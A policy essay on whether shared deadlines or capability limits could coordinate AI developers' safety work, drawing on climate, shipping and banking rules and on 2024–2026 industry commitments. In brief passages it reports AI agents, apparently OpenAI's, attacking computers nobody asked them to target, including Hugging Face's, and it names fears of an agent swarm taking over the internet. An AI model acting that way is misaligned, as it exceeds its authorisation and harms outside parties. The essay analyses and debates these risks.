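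Anthropic's own position changed quickly that month. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as progress at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. By 6 November Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in another amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. An agreement reviewed annually could have missed all of this, so it would need certain events to trigger an early review.

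*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that those events are also getting harder to measure. A reviewer whose tests cannot distinguish between two very capable models may also be unable to tell whether safety work has kept up with them.

Some researchers at AI developers would replace dates with measurements. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt "common limits" on its models' abilities and cross each limit only after it could understand and monitor AI well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned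 that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss while its products became much more capable.

A shared limit on capability would also spread the burden of safety work differently from a shared date. Developers that start on the same day all take on the burden at once, even if one is far ahead. With a shared limit, the leader reaches it first and has to wait while its rivals catch up. The leader would therefore lose much of its advantage, which is what developers fear from moving first, although no rival could pass the limit without meeting the same safety requirement.

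## Common dates in climate, shipping and banking rules

Governments have set common dates for rivals in other fields, with mixed results. Countries agreed on the years in which their climate pledges should end. Ships of every nation had to meet a new fuel limit from the same day. The main financial centres agreed on a date for new rules on banks' trading risks, but each had to write the rules into its own law, and several delayed doing so because others had not acted.

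### Climate pledges that end in the same year

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. According to *COP26 Negotiations Explained*, countries must set out increasingly ambitious plans every five years, and the first new or updated plans were due by 2020. The agreement did not fix how long a pledge should last. The United States initially promised to cut emissions to 26–28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, while the European Union promised to cut them to at least 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. Anyone adding up the world's pledges for 2030 had to guess what the United States would do in the five years after its pledge ended.

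Negotiators argued for years about whether later pledges should run for five years or ten. Many small island states and the poorest countries wanted five, because a ten-year pledge could lock in a weak target even if clean technology became much cheaper. Five-year pledges would also match the agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress, and the politicians who made them would be more likely to still be in office when they ended. Ten-year pledges would give governments more time to plan. Power stations and grids take years to build, and a government may need two or three years to turn a target into law, which leaves little time to act before a five-year pledge ends.

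The UN climate summit in Glasgow in November 2021 reached a compromise on "common time frames" (decision 6/CMA.3, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*). The decision encourages countries to submit a pledge in 2025 that ends in 2035, another in 2030 that ends in 2040, and so on every five years. A country that keeps to this schedule always has a target at least five years away, which avoids the final-year problem that theory predicts for agreements with a fixed end.

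The decision does not require countries to use these dates, and they can still choose their own starting points, so two pledges that end in the same year can be hard to compare. China's pledge for 2035, for example, is a cut of 7–10 percent from whatever its peak emissions turn out to be.

Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their pledges by the first deadline under the new schedule, 10 February 2025, which was nine months before that year's summit in Belém, Brazil. The total reached 64 by the end of September and about 120 by the end of the summit in November. Many governments seem to have treated the summit as the real deadline, probably because arriving without a pledge would have been embarrassing and missing the February date had no consequences.

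The new pledges were only slightly stronger. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But about 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method, and the programme expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The common end date may not have contributed to the remaining 0.1°C or so, since countries owed a new pledge in 2025 whatever end year they chose.

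Other countries kept submitting pledges after President Trump began the American withdrawal in January 2025. This is weak evidence that an agreement with common dates can survive the loss of a very large member, because submitting a climate pledge requires almost nothing of a government. The difficult steps, such as taxing fuel or closing power stations, come later, and no common date applies to them.

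### One day for every ship

The shipping rule cost money from the first day. Large ships have traditionally burned heavy fuel oil, a cheap, high-sulphur product left over from refining. Its exhaust damages lungs and causes acid rain. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, lowered the maximum sulphur content of ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. Ships could keep using the old fuel if they had a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust.

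Governments had chosen the date in 2008, with the option of waiting until 2025 if a review found that clean fuel would be too scarce. According to DNV's *Global sulphur cap*, IMO confirmed the 2020 date after reviewing fuel supplies. It did so in October 2016, so shipowners and refineries had more than three years to prepare.

Refiners and shipowners needed a date because neither group could easily start without the other. A refinery that switched to low-sulphur fuel years early would have found few buyers outside the coastal areas that already had stricter limits. A shipowner who bought the fuel early would have paid more than rivals for the same voyage and lost customers. In early January 2020, the new fuel cost about $300 a tonne more than the old fuel in Singapore, the largest refuelling port, which added $15,000 a day for a ship that burns 50 tonnes a day. Because nearly every owner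 had to pay this, they could pass on much of the cost.

Before the change, forecasts of the extra fuel cost went as high as $60 billion a year. The cost in 2020 was probably far lower, because the pandemic reduced demand for oil and the price difference fell to well under $100 a tonne by late spring. At a difference of $60 a tonne, the same ship would pay $3,000 more a day.

The smaller price difference also made cheating less tempting, so the rule had an easier first year than anyone could have planned. On a twenty-day crossing, the ship could save $300,000 by burning the old fuel when the difference was $300, but only $60,000 when it was $60. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the cost of getting caught would have to exceed $3 million to deter cheating at the $300 difference, and $600,000 at the $60 difference.

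### How ports enforced the limit

Governments also made cheating easier to prove. In October 2018, according to IMO, they agreed to ban ships from carrying non-compliant fuel. The ban took effect on 1 March 2020, two months after the limit itself. Mondaq's *What is IMO 2020?* explains that it covers fuel for the ship's own use and exempts ships with approved scrubbers. Under the ban, an inspector who found high-sulphur fuel in the tanks of a ship without an approved scrubber no longer had to show that the ship had burned it at sea.

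According to AOG Digital's *BIMCO Hails Carriage Ban*, Lars Robert Pedersen, deputy head of the shipowners' association BIMCO, called the ban "critical" for enforcement and was pleased that the industry had kept its fixed date. Some people were worried about the safety and supply of the new fuels, so governments agreed to collect data on both without postponing the limit.

Both the country where a ship is registered and the countries whose ports it visits can enforce the rule. The port countries matter more, because owners can register ships in countries with weak oversight but still have to unload their cargo somewhere. In January 2020 two large groups of port authorities, the Paris and Tokyo MOUs, jointly announced that they would inspect ships for compliance, and the Palau Ship Registry passed the warning on to the ships it registers. Penalties vary by country, but an owner loses money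 every day a ship is held in port.

Most ships seem to have complied. IMO credits the limit with a 70 percent cut in shipping's sulphur oxide emissions. In 2020 it received only 55 reports of compliant fuel being unavailable, when more than 60,000 ships were trading, according to IBIA's *IMO hails effective and successful 2020 sulphur limit*. But IMO was judging its own rule, and operators that cheat do not report themselves. IBJ Online's *Pandemic masks sulphur compliance picture* (2020) reports that Hill Dickinson, a law firm, warned that the pandemic would make early compliance hard to assess.

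Independent measurements are more convincing. A team led by Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science found that the average sulphur content of ships' fuel in the open ocean fell nearly tenfold, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study Finds Major Drop in Ship Sulfur Emissions Following IMO Regulations* (2025). Only a few ships broke the new limit, whereas many had broken the old one, which was seven times looser. The old limit also applied to every ship, so a common rule alone cannot explain the improvement. The ban on carrying high-sulphur fuel and the threat of inspections probably helped.

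Because of the single date, every ship also faced the new fuel's problems at about the same time. BIMCO (2020) and three other shipping associations surveyed the industry in the first months and expected problems with fuel quality and safety to continue. If AI developers all adopted the same new safety test on one day, a flaw in the test would affect all of them. A trial period before the common date would reduce this risk.

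### A banking date that governments moved

Banks hold capital, mostly money from their shareholders, to absorb losses without failing. The 2008 financial crisis showed that many held too little against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they traded. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, adopted a stricter standard called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, and it published the final version in 2019.

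The members agreed to apply the standard from 1 January 2022 and then moved the date to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). They moved it together, so the delay gave no member an advantage. But the committee cannot make law, and each government later set its own date.

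| Date of decision | Who acted | New position on the trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EU | Start moves from January 2025 to January 2026 |
| January 2025 | UK | Start moves from January 2026 to January 2027 |
| June 2025 | EU | Start moves to January 2027 |
| January 2026 | UK | January 2027 for the standard method, January 2028 for banks' own risk models |
| March 2026 | US | New proposal with no start date |
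| June 2026 | EU | Start stays at January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |

Canada and Japan applied the rules without waiting. The EU and Britain said they were delaying because of what other countries were doing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), the British regulator's final rules, cites uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards, along with competitiveness and growth. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) quotes the British government as saying that moving ahead of those jurisdictions would risk "additional operational burdens and complexity".

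EU law allowed the Commission to postpone the trading rules by up to two years in total, and the June 2025 decision used up the second year. The same law let the Commission soften the rules for up to three years, so it did that in June 2026 because it could not postpone them again. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes the result as a three-year delay, although the rules formally begin in January 2027.

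The main relief is a multiplier that each bank can use if the new rules would raise its capital requirement. If a bank needed capital of 100 under the old rules and 125 under the new ones, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring it back to 100. The bank would recalculate the multiplier every three months. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the plan takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a review period of up to six months. The EU would then have kept its start date while giving up much of the rules' effect on capital. An agreement among AI developers could fail in the same way if every developer started on the agreed day but with generous exemptions.

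### Waiting for the largest market

American regulators have repeatedly revised their plans. A 2023 proposal for the wider Basel package would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 version by 9 percent for the largest global banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In March 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that the newest proposals together would reduce large banks' requirements "by a small amount" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital*). These figures cover different banks and more than the trading rules, but each is lower than the one before.

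The American version of the trading rules is softer too. The derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, calculates that the American changes cut by 59 percent the extra capital that banks need when they use their own risk models (Bautzer (2026), in *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). ISDA was asking for further reductions at the time, but its figure shows why European banks would object to following the original standard.

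Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that banks' risk teams will struggle to get resources to prepare without an American deadline. American banking and housing groups have asked for the rules to start no earlier than 2028, according to Wolak (2026), in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules by the end of the month. The vote would come almost four years after the date the Basel members had agreed on.

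Delay can also make a rule more expensive for those who still want to apply it. Under the new standard, a bank that uses its own models needs more capital for risks with too few recorded prices. Outside companies could collect and sell these prices, but the Commission says few have done so because few banks use the new models and major jurisdictions are late in applying the standard. The capital requirement is therefore higher than expected, which gives the Commission another reason to soften it. In shipping, by contrast, a firm date let refineries invest in the new fuel knowing that ships would have to buy it.

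Changing the date for only part of a rule also causes problems. When the British regulator proposed to delay only the new risk models, all seven organisations that responded supported the delay, but six pointed out difficulties, such as having to run old and new systems side by side for a year. Some also wanted permission to keep the old standard method. The regulator refused, because the banks with existing models, typically those with the largest trading risks, could then have used outdated rules while their smaller rivals used the new ones.

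### How much fear of moving first explains

Fear of acting first seems to have been an important reason for the European delays. The EU has applied every other part of the final Basel package since January 2025 and has postponed only the trading rules. Banks compete across borders most easily in trading, so acting alone should cost EU banks the most there.

But trading rules are also unusually complicated, and regulators found faults in these. Some trading desks failed one test even though their risk models may have been sound. Banks also prefer lower capital requirements whatever foreign regulators do, and citing unfair foreign competition makes that preference easier to defend. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission will start work on lasting changes to keep its rules level with American ones, so the dispute has shifted from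 who should move first to how strict the rules should be.

Canada's and Japan's decisions did not reassure Europe, because one large rival that stays out matters more than several small ones that take part. In the opening example, a developer that judges its safety programme at five years breaks even once 60 percent of its rivals have joined. If rivals count by their share of the business, any rival with more than 40 percent can stop the others from reaching that level. It can do this without openly opposing the agreement, by leaving its own date uncertain.

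Even the countries that acted early may not keep the stricter rules. Bank of Montreal and UBS already operate under the new standard, but both think regulators could still follow the softer American approach, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). The common date has survived only in part since the United States fell behind, with some members acting and others waiting.

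### Why some dates held better than others

These three cases can show which conditions were present when a common date held and when it did not. They cannot show what common dates do in general, because they were hand-picked, they differ in much more than their dates, and none has a comparison group of countries or companies that faced the same rule without a common date.

| | Climate pledges | Ship fuel | Bank trading rules |
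|---|---|---|---|
| What was common | The end year of pledges | The limit and its start date | The standard and its intended start date |
| Was compliance visible? | Pledges immediately, emissions after a year or more | Yes, from fuel samples and exhaust | Governments' rules, yes; banks' own models, mostly to supervisors |
| Was there a penalty? | None for a late or weak pledge | Yes, varying by country | For banks, but not for governments that delayed |
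| Could outsiders gain? | Yes, from other countries' cuts | Very little, because ports inspect foreign ships | Yes, from lower requirements in competing markets |
| Did the date change behaviour? | Little; it mainly organised the pledges | Yes | Partly; banks prepared, then several governments moved it |

Shipping had all the favourable conditions at once, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. Governments had also agreed in advance on one reason for postponing the limit, one review to decide whether that reason applied, and one later date. The review's decision was final. The Basel members had no comparable procedure, so each government could decide for itself whether its rivals' delay justified its own.

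### What AI development has in common with each case

AI is most like shipping in needing advance notice of rules. A developer such as Anthropic books chips long before it needs them, much as refineries had to invest before the fuel limit began. Governments could also use access to large markets to enforce rules, partly as ports do with foreign ships, because a government can set rules for any foreign developer that sells to its citizens.

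The comparison with shipping is weaker for compliance. An inspector can measure the sulphur in a ship's fuel within days, but nobody can measure the safety of an AI model as precisely. A developer can also use a dangerous model internally for months without selling it, whereas a ship has to enter ports, where it can be inspected, to earn money.

The ban on carrying fuel suggests a partial answer. A rule could prohibit something inspectors can find, instead of an act they would have to catch. It may be hard to prove that a developer used certain chips for forbidden research, but a rule could require auditors to monitor every large group of chips and treat an unmonitored group as a violation in itself. Lifland's proposal for audited reports on computing power would provide much of the information needed. The rule would still miss research that needs few chips.

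Voluntary safety plans look more like climate pledges than shipping or banking rules. Each developer chooses its own measures, so a common end date alone would not make the plans comparable, and the harm from weak plans would fall mostly on other people. The Glasgow schedule's ten-year period is far too long for AI, but a shorter version could work. If developers made two-year commitments and renewed them every year, they would always have at least one year of commitments ahead. The experience of 2025 suggests some developers would renew late unless they lost something by doing so.

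Banking is the closest match for the competition among AI developers and governments. In both, a few large companies compete across borders, their governments write separate rules, and the United States is by far the most important market. The American government's reluctance to slow its AI companies could give other governments a reason to wait, as a similar reluctance did with bank capital rules.

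Coordination is easier in AI in one respect: most of the leading developers are American, so a single American law could bind most of them from the same day without waiting for a committee of governments. But their main remaining rivals would be Chinese, and the American developers might ask Congress to delay the law until China acted too.

AI developers also have far fewer binding duties than banks, which makes delay more dangerous. While governments argued about the new trading rules, banks still had to hold capital under the old ones. If AI developers agreed on a strict standard for 2028 and then postponed it to 2030, they could spend the two extra years under very few binding rules. They could reduce this danger by adopting a weaker standard immediately and keeping it in force until the stricter one began.

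## Agreements among AI developers, from Seoul to the pacing proposals of 2026

AI developers have given themselves a common deadline once. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In these documents, a company explains how it will recognise and control severe risks from its models. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with smaller developers from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

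### Who met the Paris deadline

Three of the sixteen developers had detailed safety frameworks before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, ten had one, if a draft from xAI counts.

| Position in March 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) |
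| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarized its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung covered only on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published. So seven of the thirteen companies that still needed a framework produced one.

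METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four more companies that joined after Seoul. The American companies Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed the same six companies as not having published a framework. Some had little to report. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before Seoul.

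The deadline seems to have affected when companies published. Meta's framework came out on 3 February 2025, Microsoft's on 8 February and Amazon's on 10 February, the day the summit opened. Many governments likewise finished their climate pledges just in time for a summit. It is harder to say whether these companies would have published anything without a deadline, because no similar group made the same promise without one.

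An earlier promise gives a rough comparison. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That promise had no deadline, and it required more of the companies, since handing over an unreleased model is riskier than publishing a document.

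xAI set itself a second deadline and missed it. It promised to revise its draft within three months and published the final version in August 2025, about three months late.

### Publishing a framework and paying for safety

The Seoul deadline applied only to publication. The companies also promised to give their safety work "sufficient resources" and to "continually invest" in it, but they named no amount or date. OpenAI signed the same month it disbanded a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

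The companies' most demanding promise was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The companies did not set a second deadline or appoint anyone to check the frameworks. METR listed the frameworks on its own initiative.

Without a common template, the frameworks differed a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In the final version of its framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. Outsiders can check that threshold, but it is very undemanding.

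Seoul is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a common horizon. A common date got several companies to publish safety frameworks at about the same time, but this required little of them. There was almost no first-mover disadvantage for the date to reduce, since three companies had already published frameworks on their own. The companies published no figures for safety spending before or after the deadline, so nobody can tell whether it rose.

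The frameworks have since become more important in the United States, because California's SB 53 makes the largest developers follow the ones they publish. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies the law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. But the law also lets these developers use any exceptions they have written into their frameworks.

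### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several developers have written such exceptions to avoid being bound by safeguards that their rivals ignore. Anthropic's have grown broader over time.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the company "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions".

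Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

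With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause alone. Two and a half years earlier, it had said it would stop unless the world faced an emergency. It now said it would delay dangerous work only if it had a significant lead over its rivals, and it kept the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

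OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under an exception added in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

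In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's framework of the same month contained a less obvious exception. Its strictest rules applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they might not apply once a rival had released something equally dangerous.

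These clauses are conditional commitments in reverse, because the developer starts alone and may stop if another developer misbehaves. The promise is easier to make because the developer can get out of it, but a single careless rival may be enough to release it. If a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping comparable safeguards for a year, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent.

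The clauses could also discourage rivals from being careless, just as the threat of a renewed race keeps firms at a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But rivals would need to know what would trigger the clauses, and the companies have not agreed on what makes safeguards "comparable". Each decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that they are not.

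### Safeguards that start at a capability

Apart from the deadline for publishing them, the frameworks mostly tie their requirements to capabilities rather than dates. A developer has to add safeguards when its models can do something dangerous, so rivals may have to pay for the same safeguard at different times.

Leading developers have sometimes adopted stricter safeguards within a short time of each other. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI applied stricter safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent eight weeks later, on 17 July. If a developer loses 3 a quarter by acting alone, as in the opening example, it would lose a little under 2 in eight weeks, out of the 24 that its safety programme would otherwise earn over five years,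 but it would lose all 24 if its rivals were two years behind.

Faster progress shortens this wait. If AI improves twice as fast, a rival that needed six months to reach the leader's level will need about three. Capability triggers could then work more like a common date, at least among companies that improve at similar speeds and set similar thresholds.

But under current frameworks, the developer itself decides when its model has crossed the threshold. A developer that wants to delay its obligations can test later, or choose a definition of danger that its model is less likely to meet. A date leaves much less to argue about, but it may come after models have become dangerous, or burden a company whose models are still harmless.

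Developers could combine the two. Once any company reported crossing a threshold, all the others would have three months to install the same safeguards or show that their models were still below the threshold. In the opening example, the leader would lose at most 3, however far behind its rivals were. It might still hesitate to report, because doing so would start the three-month period and reveal how far it had got.

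### From the employees' statement to the Paris Call

In 2026 the discussion moved from safeguards for individual models to the speed of development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed in July, asked only that the American government back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet or commit the signatories to any action.

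The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A public list of names reduces the doubt about others' intentions that can keep players in an assurance game from cooperating. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic. But signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence of what their companies would do if a delay meant losing customers.

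Company leaders were also converging on outside testing. In July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about how large the government's role should be. By September the three companies were discussing an industry body to test models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

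In mid-September Amodei proposed a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Anthropic committed unconditionally to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to take part. A wider agreement would require authoritarian governments, above all China's, to take part.

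Amodei does not propose a start or end date for any limit. The closest he comes to a time horizon in the essay is his hope that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. In Gan's main scenario, even a year of delay under a common rule considerably reduces the risk.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the countries included France and Canada, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call,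 but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

Amodei outlined a possible American law in a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalize them over time.

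| Document in 2026 | Promised whatever others do | Left to others or to later agreement | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | Tools for pacing | None |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Common standards, limits on speed, agreement with China | Evaluators immediately |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Updated standards, possible laws | "Regular" meetings |
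| Paris Call, November | Some outside testing, incident alerts | Common limits on risk | None |
| Amodei's second essay, November | First steps at Anthropic | A law for all developers | None |

None of the five sets an end date, a review date or a penalty. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, with ten principles for responsible development that came out of a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

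### What the White House accord asks for

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord is the most important of these agreements because the leading American developers all signed it on the same day. The six companies that signed are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Donald Trump also signed it. The accord is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

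Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company has to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
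2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies committed to these measures whether or not a law requires them, and none made its promise conditional on the others'. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

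The companies signed on the same date but did not say when the four layers had to be in place, so one that appoints its auditor in 2029 could claim to have kept its word. They also left each company to decide how strict its controls should be. The auditor checks whether those controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so weak controls that work as designed would pass.

The accord does not limit the speed of development either. In Gan's model, extra safety work without such a limit prevents far fewer catastrophes than a common rule on research does. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

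Opinions differed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a positive step towards an industry standard, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. The Cato Institute, which published that assessment, generally prefers self-regulation to government rules.

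Basu adds that *The New York Times* reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee should prevent this kind of failure, but it can act only on warnings that reach it, and its members serve a company that loses money by delaying.

### Whether the leading company should write the rules

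Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei is probably sincere. But Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for it. A requirement to do what Anthropic already does would burden only its rivals. Karpf adds that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way, and that it was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing.

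This is a good reason to be suspicious of the details, but more so for some proposals than others. Rivals would bear most of the cost of a rule on evaluators if Anthropic already had them. But a limit on capability or automated research would restrict the leading company first. Anthropic has also asked for a law, which it could not revise at will. In the November essay, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm its carelessness causes even if it complied with every rule. Both would expose Anthropic to costs that it could have tried to avoid.

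Amodei also argues that moving first can be an advantage. New recruits often say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

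The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of their own company, and the mechanism probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to get other companies to improve, which speeds everyone up. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes the company's record justifies the strategy.

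Hassabis's proposal offers a possible compromise on who should write the rules. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. The industry supplies the expertise and most of the money, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. An AI body of this kind could update its tests much faster than Congress could amend a law. Without compulsory membership, however, companies could ignore rules they disliked, as they can under the Seoul commitments.

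### The limits that competition law sets

Competition law may prevent AI developers from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown closely resembles such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic raised as a possibility earlier that year. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

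Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

Courts and regulators have some reason to be strict, because companies have also coordinated to avoid paying for safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to install pollution controls only on a uniform date, and then of working together to delay them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A common date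 can therefore hold back the company that would have moved first, as well as protect it.

Developers can reduce this danger by agreeing on a latest date instead of a single one. If all of them must start a safety programme by January 2028, any of them can start earlier and advertise the fact. A rule that nobody may release a model before a certain day would help most with the race to release, but it is harder to defend because it directly limits what customers can buy. The accord does little to slow the race because the companies can sell whatever they like, and for the same reason it probably runs little legal risk.

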